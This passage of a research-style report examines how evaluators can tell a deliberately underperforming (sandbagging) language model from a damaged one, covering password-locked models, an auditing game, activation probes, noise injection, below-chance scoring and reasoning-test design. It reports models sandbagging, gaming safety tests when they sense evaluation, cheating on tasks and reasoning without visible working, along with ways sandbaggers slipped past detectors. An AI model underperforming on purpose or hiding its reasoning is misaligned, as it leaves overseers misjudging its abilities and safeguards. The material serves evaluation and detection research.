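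The test covers the whole calculation up to that layer, so it can also reveal faults in the processor or its cache. It would have missed the bug that made Claude's software drop the most likely token, because that happened after the last layer. It also can't detect anything that was already wrong when the operator saved the reference numbers, such as poisoned training data or a tampered file. Servers can round the same calculation slightly differently depending on how they group requests, so an operator would have to run the test under fixed conditions to avoid false alarms.

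An alarm doesn't identify the cause, either. Tahmasivand and colleagues deliberately treat accidents and attacks alike. This makes sense for repairing the model, but it leaves the operator to find out whether there was an attack.

To catch damage that changes answers subtly, they suggest adding ordinary questions with known answers, along with checks of arithmetic, units and dates, but they haven't measured how well these would work. The questions would test the whole service, including the step that picks each token, and an outsider could ask them too. But any fixed set of questions can miss damage confined to subjects it doesn't cover.

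## Can an evaluator tell a model that is holding back from one that is damaged?

An evaluator usually can't tell from the answers alone. Researchers have trained strong models to make the same mistakes as weaker ones, and a team that had 240 working hours to examine five models misjudged three. Training a suspect model on a single correct solution works better, because a large and sudden improvement suggests it already had the ability. A model that doesn't improve could be damaged or still holding back.

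### A low score with the ability intact

A damaged model that writes well seems more capable than it is, whereas a sandbagging model seems less capable than it is. A company that relied on a sandbagging model's score could therefore release the model with too few safeguards, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

Van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. According to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), their 2024 work showed that a prompt or extra training could make models do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. In a table of scores, this would look much like the selective loss that a lesion causes.

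Researchers can't easily establish whether a model has a strategy, so they often study *password-locked* models, which are trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a particular string. Without the password, the model's answer for the cost of the teacher's pencils might be $36, and with it, the correct $39. The password doesn't help with the problem, so the improvement shows that the model could already solve it. But the model has only learned to do badly under certain conditions, and it may not have a strategy.

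Sandbagging could arise in several ways, according to Taylor and colleagues. Someone might train a model to fool evaluators, or a model might hold back in pursuit of some goal. A developer might also try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. Because the developer meant to damage the model, the low score makes the attempt look successful.

### Do models hold back without being told to?

According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence yet of models trying it spontaneously.

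However, a prompt can cause sandbagging without asking for it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models underperformed after a prompt led them to believe that models with high ability would be shut down or have that ability removed. Its own experiments suggest that cues about an evaluation's consequences can make models underperform even if nobody has trained them to deceive. Researchers wrote those scenarios, so the results don't show how often models sandbag in ordinary testing.

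A model that holds back only during tests has to recognize when it is being tested, and recent models often suspect that they are. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

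Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model judged whether this awareness had shaped a real choice. It judged that it had in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 32–36% of those from three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

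A model can score below its usual level because it has misunderstood a test, even if it is neither damaged nor holding back. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

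In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. It also measured honesty rather than ability, so it isn't evidence of sandbagging.

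A model's written reasoning might reveal a decision to underperform, but some models can now do substantial reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

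### Five models and 240 hours

Taylor and colleagues tested detection methods in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some honest and some password-locked. The blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered hard science questions, programming, general reasoning, tic-tac-toe and hacking exercises.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read answers, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 correct solutions from a stronger model. It had one model it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B, but the rules barred it from finding out which models the five suspects came from. It therefore couldn't compare a suspect with an intact original, which is the usual way to find damage.

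To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each correct accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The table shows the blue team's probabilities.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
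| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in phase one, and only Cedar and Maple in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the winning rule, but even without the exaggeration it would have accused the wrong models.

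### Why the answers gave so little away

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model. One question was how many musical instruments someone has, given a list of five trombones, one each of six other instruments, a couch and four chairs. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, and nothing in its response suggested that it could have answered correctly. It listed the items in good English, wrote that chairs aren't instruments but counted them anyway, and counted the five trombones as one. The weaker model made similar mistakes and answered 6.

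Genuine mistakes could look deliberate. The blue team used AI agents to search the answers for suspicious patterns, and one agent wrongly concluded that Baobab was sandbagging. Its evidence included the calculation "33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9" in an otherwise orderly explanation, and a score of 49.9%, which it flagged as suspiciously close to half. The pruned model that multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 might well have raised the same suspicion.

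An evaluator who expects too much of a weak model can find it suspicious. The blue team found Yew suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the team's own trusted model with useless layers added, which made it look larger, so the team expected more of it. An evaluator who doesn't know that a model has been heavily compressed could make the same mistake.

The blue team also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability. Some gave worked examples, and others contained irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Many of these prompts helped honest models at least as much as sandbaggers. Cedar improved less than Yew, and the team found no reliable way to tell a suspicious gain from an ordinary one.

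These methods had worked better in an easier practice round. The red team had trained its sandbaggers on answers that a model wrote when told to underperform, and its honest models had no odd habits. In 40 hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. Reading the answers may therefore expose a clumsy sandbagger.

### What one correct solution can reveal

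In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained a suspect on one correct solution to a problem it had struggled with, then gave it the whole test again. The team caught Cedar because its scores rose sharply. The rise was roughly in line with how much Cedar had been holding back, and it took Cedar's scores above those it got with the password.

The team ran out of time before it could try this training on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterward, Oak gained about 35 percentage points. The training therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers.

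A single solution can't teach a model much science or programming, so a large gain on varied problems probably means that the model already had the ability. Smaller gains are ambiguous, because an honest model might also improve if the example shows it a better way to lay out its work. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. The blue team kept whichever stage of training scored highest, which would tend to exaggerate any gain.

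Even a large gain can be misleading if the test is too predictable. Nearly every model reached almost 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could copy a winning game.

Pruned models recover much more slowly, so a model that regains everything from one example is unlikely to have lost whole layers. But nobody in the auditing game tried the method on a damaged model. The rules kept each honest model within five points of its original score because the researchers had no reliable way to verify that a weakened model had really lost an ability. Some damage might also be quick to fix. For example, one concise solution might help a quantized model that finds the right answer but then fails to stop.

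A model that doesn't improve after training may still be sandbagging. Training on one kind of test usually improved Cedar's performance on the others, but it didn't work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't restore any hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of a goal, since goal-driven models might adapt to resist the training. Both of their sandbaggers came from the same original model.

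For now, they advise developers to train models on demonstrations from the test, to remove any sandbagging. This can make the score more accurate even if nobody finds out why it was low.

### Looking for deception inside the model

An *activation probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers as input instead of its answers. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish the numbers a model produces when told to play an honest character from those it produces when told to play a dishonest one. The team then ran the probes while the model took the tests.

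The probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, and the researchers later confirmed that the scores fell when they supplied the password. This was arguably the best evidence available in phase one. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probe for Oak didn't work at all.

Soopal and colleagues found that a probe that seemed to detect sandbagging had learned to recognize extra training instead. They trained it to distinguish a sandbagging model from the original model, which it did almost perfectly. But it also flagged 99% of the examples from two versions of the original that had been given harmless extra training.

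A probe trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from a harmless version worked on that pair but not on new ones. The researchers tested the probe on each of five pairs after training it on the other four. It met their standard for accuracy and false alarms on only one of the five, or two when they trained it on a wider variety of harmless models. Quantization and pruning also change a model's internal activity, so a probe like this might mistake a damaged model for a sandbagger.

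Soopal and colleagues found that a detector can catch one sandbagging model but fail once the person training the model adapts to the detector.

### Scoring worse than a guess

Clinical psychologists test for feigned impairment with questions that have only a few possible answers, usually two. A patient who remembers nothing and guesses on 100 two-choice questions should get about 50 right, and will get 35 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. A patient who scores that low has probably recognized many of the right answers and avoided them.

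*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that below-chance scores are strong evidence of feigning but are rare even among people who feign. A patient who deliberately gets 50 out of 100 on a two-choice test looks the same as one who is guessing. Clinicians therefore combine several tests.

Cacioli tried this approach on three small language models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, telling them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 scores was significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law.

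Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly kept giving the same answers when told to underperform. But they were able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. They apparently didn't treat "underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and avoid it.

Two much stronger models did fall below chance in a later experiment. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, first worked out the lowest score to expect from a model that pays no attention to which answer is right:

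expected score = p_A × q_A + p_B × q_B + p_C × q_C + p_D × q_D

Here p is the share of questions for which that letter is correct, and q is how often the model chooses it. The result can't be lower than the smallest p. In this test the least common correct answer was D, at 23.7%, so a model that always answered D would score 23.7%. A model that ignored the content in any other way would score at least that much on average.

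The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to get only a certain percentage of 250 questions right.

| Score requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | Not tested |

A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250, far fewer than guessing would typically produce. Claude's 22.4% is only slightly below that level, and chance alone typically shifts a score on 250 questions by almost 3 points, so this score doesn't show whether Claude was holding back.

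A model can easily underperform without triggering this test. When told to answer as a beginner would, GPT-5.6 scored 32.0%, down from 96.8%. The lower score is still above the floor and could pass for real weakness.

A below-chance score also doesn't prove intent, as both Cacioli and Gan and colleagues point out. Claude and Gemini were following instructions. A fault in the serving software could have the same effect, even on a model capable of answering correctly, if it regularly discarded the model's first choice, much as the bug in Anthropic's token-picking step sometimes did.

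### A sudden preference for one letter

The third model in Cacioli's pilot, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, by choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time. In physics, its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was E rose by about 33 points because it chose E so often.

The test might simply have put tempting wrong answers at E and F. To check, Cacioli reordered the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E 51% of the time with the original order and 50% with the new one. It got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

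The preference was less consistent on individual questions. Llama gave the same letter in both orders only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed rule. The pattern therefore appears in totals over many questions but doesn't predict each answer.

An evaluator can easily check for a preference for E using only the model's answers. But only one of the three models showed it, and Cacioli doesn't know how often it would appear in models that aren't sandbagging. Earlier researchers found that honest models also favor certain answer positions, and some of them attributed this to uncertainty. A damaged model that had become less sure of its answers might do the same, so a new preference for E would be a reason to investigate, not proof of sandbagging.

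### Adding damage to find hidden ability

Another method is to damage the suspect model slightly and see whether its score goes up. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights:

new weight = old weight + ε

Here ε is a random number, drawn separately for each weight, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The researchers tried values of σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. An honest model should usually get worse, because random changes to its weights make its calculations less accurate. A sandbagging model has an ability and a mechanism that suppresses it. If the noise disrupts that mechanism before it damages the ability, the score rises.

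Tice and colleagues found that noise consistently improved the scores of models they had told to sandbag. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of individual attempts produced a larger improvement than any they had seen in the same model when it wasn't sandbagging. Noise also raised the scores of password-locked models, but never when the prompt contained the password, as one would expect if the noise was breaking the lock.

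The amount of noise that worked varied between models and tests, so an evaluator would have to try many levels. Also, a higher score reveals hidden ability only if it is well above chance. For example, if a model scored 1% on four-option questions by avoiding the right answers, noise that made its choices random would raise its score to about 25%.

Later results are less encouraging. After the auditing game, when Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were sandbagging, they tried a related method that adds noise to a model's activations. They concluded that with great effort it might have worked nearly as well as training on one correct solution, but with false alarms. They suspect that noise can also raise the score of an honest model that hadn't been performing at its best.

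Gan and colleagues added noise to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, which wasn't sandbagging, to try to lower its accuracy. Its accuracy changed by less than a point until the noise was strong enough to make the model collapse. A model that isn't holding back should behave this way. A model that was already damaged would probably not improve either, though none of these experiments tested one.

### Does the model fail on the right questions?

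A model that is truly weak usually fails the hardest questions first. Gan and colleagues checked whether an artificially lowered score follows the same pattern. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adjusted the strength of the effect until the two models had about the same accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

On the hardest third of the questions, the smaller model got 15% right and the altered one got 41%. The altered model missed more of the easy questions, which offset this lead. It also gave its most common answer letter 46% of the time, compared with about 27% for the smaller model. When the researchers lowered the altered model's score much further, that share rose to 97%.

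People who examined individual mistakes saw no such difference. Two annotators sorted 740 answers by type of error, such as a wrong calculation or a wrong method, without knowing which model had written them. On the multiple-choice questions, the two models had practically the same mix of errors. The difference appeared only when the researchers compared results across many questions. On tasks that required calling software tools, they found little difference even then.

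Mild quantization tends to make a model fail the hardest problems but not the easy ones. If a model fails easy questions and still solves hard ones, mild quantization doesn't explain this well. But the model could still be damaged in some other way, since layer pruning and bit-flip attacks can both make a model fail easy problems.

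## What would a test aimed at reasoning need?

A test aimed at reasoning would need to measure writing and reasoning separately and compare both with a reference model. The reasoning problems should be new, range from easy to very hard, and require many consecutive steps. A few dozen problems can reveal a severe loss, but detecting a loss of three percentage points can take more than a thousand. The Kimi Vendor Verifier already covers long solutions, but no published test appears to meet all of these requirements.

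### How clinicians estimate what a patient has lost

Clinicians assessing dementia or a brain injury seldom have the patient's test scores from before the illness or injury. They can instead estimate the patient's earlier ability from a skill that tends to survive damage, often reading irregular words aloud, and compare that estimate with how the patient performs now.

*Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer's disease* (Marier, Dadar and colleagues, 2024) explains the logic with the word "pint". The usual spelling rules would make it rhyme with "mint", so a reader has to know the word to pronounce it correctly. Someone who can read many such words probably had a large vocabulary before the illness, and vocabulary correlates with general intelligence.

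The best-known version is the National Adult Reading Test, which has 50 words. An equation from 2018, one of 13 that van der Linde and Bright compare in *The prediction limits of the National Adult Reading Test*, converts the number of errors into an estimate of earlier IQ:

estimated earlier IQ = 126.41 − 0.9775 × errors

A patient who mispronounces 12 words gets an estimated earlier IQ of about 115. If the same patient now scores 95 on an IQ test, the clinician concludes that they have lost about 20 points.

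The method works fairly well in healthy people. *Two Cheers for the Cognitive Irregulars* reports that reading scores at age 77 correlated at 0.72 with the same people's intelligence scores at age 11. But the method has three known errors.

The reading skill can also decline. Among about 2,000 people, Marier and colleagues found that healthy participants made an average of 9.1 errors on the reading test and those with Alzheimer's disease made 16.5. The patients had about a year less schooling, but errors also rose with the severity of impairment within each group. The test would therefore underestimate many patients' earlier ability, and so how much they have lost.

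The 2018 equation also can't give an IQ estimate above 126 or below about 78. If a patient's IQ used to be 140, the clinician will underestimate the loss by about 14 points or more.

The third error comes from regression to the mean. *The bias in regression-based indices of premorbid IQ* (2001) shows that equations like this one greatly overestimate the chance of a decline in people of below-average ability and underestimate it in people above average. Suppose reading and IQ correlate at 0.7. Healthy people with an IQ of 130 are 30 points above average, but their reading is typically only 0.7 times as far above average. The equation multiplies that distance by 0.7 again, which gives an estimated IQ of about 115. Such a person could lose 15 points without appearing to have lost any. A healthy person with an IQ of 70 would get an estimate of about 85 and appear to have lost 15 points.

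### A discrepancy score for models

An evaluator with a reference model can measure the earlier ability directly instead of estimating it. The evaluator gives both copies the same reasoning problems and the same writing tasks, and has graders rate the writing without knowing which copy produced it. The *discrepancy score* is the standardized loss on reasoning minus the standardized loss on fluency:

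D = (R_ref − R_sus) / s_R − (F_ref − F_sus) / s_F

R is the reasoning score and F is the fluency score, for both the reference model and the suspect. Each s is the standard deviation of the differences measured between healthy copies, so a loss of 1 is about the size of an ordinary chance difference.

Suppose the reference model solves 90% of the problems, the suspect solves 81%, and s_R is 1.5 points. The reasoning loss is 9/1.5 = 6. Suppose also that the graders rate the reference model's writing at 92 out of 100 and the suspect's at 91, and that s_F is 1. The fluency loss is 1/1 = 1, so D = 6 − 1 = 5.

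If chance affects the two tests independently, D has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, among healthy copies. Only about 5% of them would have a D above 2.8 or below −2.8, so a D of 5 is strong evidence that the suspect has lost more reasoning than fluency.

Separate pass marks would be much less reliable than the discrepancy score. If a copy had a true loss of exactly 2 on both tests, and an evaluator counted any loss above 2 as a failure, one result would fall above the mark and the other below it by chance half the time. The copy would then seem to have lost only one ability. With the discrepancy score, this would happen about 5% of the time. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) found this problem in simulated patients with equal deficits on two tasks and in simulated healthy people.

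The score can mislead if one test is much less precise than the other. If the graders were so inconsistent that s_F was 4, a 4-point drop in writing quality would count as a loss of only 1. The evaluator should collect enough writing to make the fluency test sensitive, and report both losses as well as D. Losses of 6 and 1 give the same D as losses of 25 and 20, but in the second case readers would probably notice the bad writing.

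The clinical errors also have counterparts here:

- **A skill that doesn't survive:** Vocabulary is a poor choice for a compressed model, because quantization can erase the meanings of rare words.
- **A limited scale:** Two copies that both solve 98% of the problems may differ in ability, but the test is too easy to show it.
- **Regression to the mean:** Suppose a reference model solves each of 1,000 problems 90% of the time, and the evaluator keeps the 900 it solved on the first run. An undamaged copy would solve only about 810 of those, which looks like a 10-point loss. The evaluator should run the reference model again on the chosen problems and use the second score.

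### Problems with many dependent steps

The earlier example of a pruned model's 50-step solutions follows a general formula. If any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of solving a problem with n steps is:

P = pⁿ

Here p is the accuracy per step. The table compares a healthy model with a slightly less accurate damaged copy.

| Steps | Healthy (99.9% per step) | Damaged (99% per step) | Difference (points) |
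|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 53.9 |
| 250 | 77.9% | 8.1% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0% | 36.8 |

An evaluator would need about a thousand one-step questions to detect this damage reliably, but only about 15 problems with 100 steps each. Making the problems longer stops helping after about 250 steps, because the healthy model starts to fail most of them too.

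Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. It assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline.

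#### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without thinking first, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made at least one mistake. This was partly because a model's earlier mistakes in the conversation history made it more likely to make others. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, accuracy on later turns fell. Qwen3 models that thought before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

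The error rate per move can also rise with the length of the solution. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested GPT-4o on puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves. It solved 78% of those needing at least 10 moves, 34% of those needing 30 and under 10% of those needing more than 50. With a constant error rate, a model that solved 78% at 10 moves would solve 47% at 30. They fitted the results with an error rate that starts at about 2% per move and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each move. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

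#### When models do better than the formula predicts

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with 19 more recent models. The models had to repair and complete jobs that involve sending requests to software services. They succeeded on single subtasks 93% of the time. If failures had been independent, they would have completed 41% of chains of 20 subtasks, but they completed 74%. The 74% figure excludes two groups of chains that contained tasks no model could complete.

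Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that handles the early part of a job well tends to handle the later parts well too, so failures cluster in certain jobs. The grading also checked only the final result and the earlier steps that result depended on. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains typically took only 14 calls, which suggests that models could skip some of the work. A test meant to magnify small errors should therefore use problems in which the final answer depends on every step.

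#### The effect of self-correction

If a model corrects half of its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step becomes 99.5%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. The healthy model's success rate rises from 90% to 95%, so the difference between the two models shrinks from 54 points to about 35.

Real models correct themselves inconsistently. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 task attempts in which AI agents made at least one error. The agents completed the task in 60% of attempts where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from only some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Harder tasks may cause both more unrecovered errors and more failures, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused success.

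*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that without outside feedback, models can't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it. In one comparison it describes, the weakest of three models fixed 27% of its own errors and the strongest fixed 17%, so an evaluator can't assume that a better model will correct a larger share of its mistakes. Damage might also weaken self-correction, which would make long problems even more useful for detecting the damage.

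Because these effects work in different directions, an evaluator should test both copies on problems of several lengths instead of predicting long-chain results from single-step results. Testing strong models will require very long problems. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one response on Sinha and colleagues' task with at least 80% accuracy. A sum is a weak test of dependent steps, because a model can add the numbers in any order. Tracking the position of objects through a series of swaps would be better, since each swap acts on the result of the last.

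### New problems from templates

A model may have seen public problems in training, and a dishonest host can recognize them. Evaluators can avoid both risks by generating new problems from a template. *LPDS* (2026) describes templates with slots for words and numbers, which produce many versions of a problem that all require the same chain of reasoning.

The pencil problem could become this template:

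cost = price per box × (pencils needed / pencils per box, rounded up)

If a box holds 8 pencils and costs $5, a teacher who needs 100 pencils has to buy 13 boxes, for $65. But the problem's difficulty depends on the numbers. In the original, where a box holds 12 pencils, a teacher who wanted 144 would need exactly 12 boxes, so the model wouldn't have to round. If she wanted 153, that would be 12.75 boxes, and a model that wrongly rounded to the nearest whole number would still get the right answer. Large numbers would make the multiplication harder.

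This problem affected GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates to generate new versions. Its makers reported that models did worse on the new versions and took this as a sign of weak reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzed 20 models and found a statistically significant difference in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several models.

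#### Healthy models fluctuate too

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) controlled the difficulty more tightly. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They changed only the two numbers between versions, kept both at seven or below, and ran each version at least 30 times.

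GPT-4 was almost always right on one version of the question and almost always wrong on another. To check whether the models had trouble with the family relationships or the arithmetic, the researchers asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total. Models that had failed the original question did well on these, and most of the variation between versions disappeared.

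Models trained to reason did better on average, but their scores often fluctuated too. The table shows the scores of three of these models on MATH-500 and on a version of the Alice problem about friends instead of siblings.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

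Nobody had damaged these models, so a model that solves one version of a problem and fails another isn't necessarily degraded. An evaluator should give the suspect model and the reference model the same versions, drawn from many templates.

The fluctuations may be smaller in newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little, although Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models' training data included similar problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 1.3 points lower on GSM-Symbolic versions of problems than on the originals. GSM-Symbolic is a different test from the Alice problems, and there don't seem to be public results on the Alice problems for the strongest models of late 2026. A damaged copy of a stable model might still start to fluctuate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

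#### Keeping the templates secret

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't help much if a model has been trained on the template. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of the Alice problem, and its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most of them. It still did badly on a closely related problem that involved both Alice and a brother named Bob. A degraded copy trained on a public template could therefore pass a test made from that template, so evaluators should keep their templates private and replace them from time to time.

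A test aimed at reasoning also needs checks that its generated problems and grading work. For every subtask, Wan and colleagues confirmed that their grading program rejected an empty answer, accepted a correct solution and rejected a corrupted version of that solution. A reviewer still found six ways to fool the program afterwards. Running a reference model on the problems provides another check, because a problem that the model never solves can't reveal damage in a copy of that model.

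### How many problems?

Suppose a reference model solves 90% of problems and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 87%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model gets a different random set of problems, the number needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 problems. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% would take only about 60 problems.

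Giving both models the same problems can be much more efficient. The evaluator ignores problems that both solve or both fail and looks only at those where the outcomes differ. This is called McNemar's test. The number of problems needed is:

n = [ 1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²) ]² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in success rates and d is the share of problems on which the outcomes differ. If δ is 0.03 and d is 0.05, the evaluator needs about 430 problems. The reference model would solve about 17 that the suspect misses, and the suspect would solve about four that the reference model misses. An exact version of the test would need slightly more problems, because the outcomes differ on so few of them.

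In a smaller, real example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude solved 76 of 80 problems when asked for one method and 69 when asked for several. It solved eight problems only with the first prompt and one only with the second. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.039, so a split this uneven would be unusual if the prompts were equally good. Treating the two results as coming from different problems would give about 0.06, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

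The saving depends on how consistent the models are:

| Share of problems with different outcomes | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 870 |
| 20.4% | about 1,770 |

The last row shows what chance would produce if the two models' results were unrelated. In that case, testing both models on the same problems doesn't reduce the number of problems needed. Even two runs of one healthy model can differ on many problems, so an evaluator should run the reference model twice before deciding how many problems to use.

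Problems from the same template also count for less than separate ones, because a copy that fails one version may fail the others. If m problems come from each template, the effective number is roughly:

n_eff = n / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

Here ρ is how strongly results from the same template resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.2, 1,000 problems from 100 templates are only about as informative as 357 unrelated problems. Wan and colleagues had only 11 separate simulated settings for their longest chains, and calculated that treating every run as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

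Repeating each task can help if the evaluator counts how many tasks the model completes every time. Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task. Across models, the share of tasks completed at least once ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. An evaluator who counted only the best attempt would therefore miss much of the damage in an unreliable copy.

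Finally, the 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An evaluator who tested a healthy service every day would get a false alarm about once every 20 days, and one who tested five unrelated subjects at once would get at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Both would need a stricter cutoff, and therefore more test problems.

### Difficulty, subjects and ordinary use

A test needs both easy and hard problems because the same damage can be invisible at one level of difficulty and obvious at another, as it was in the 3-bit QwQ-32B. A very hard test can also hide damage, because a model that already failed nearly every problem can't score much lower. For example, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) varied the difficulty by altering 100 grade-school problems, each in seven ways at up to five levels of severity, and discarded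 versions that failed a validity check.

A test should also cover several kinds of reasoning, because lesions that ruin one kind can leave others mostly intact. Arithmetic, logic, planning and code should each have their own problems and score. The names of existing benchmarks are little help in choosing the problems, since Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on the math benchmark GSM8K depended more on recalling facts and understanding how things are related than on quantitative reasoning.

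Some problems should resemble ordinary requests and go through the product people use, because some faults appear only there, as the 2026 bug in Claude Code did. Realistic requests also make the test harder for a host or a model to recognize.

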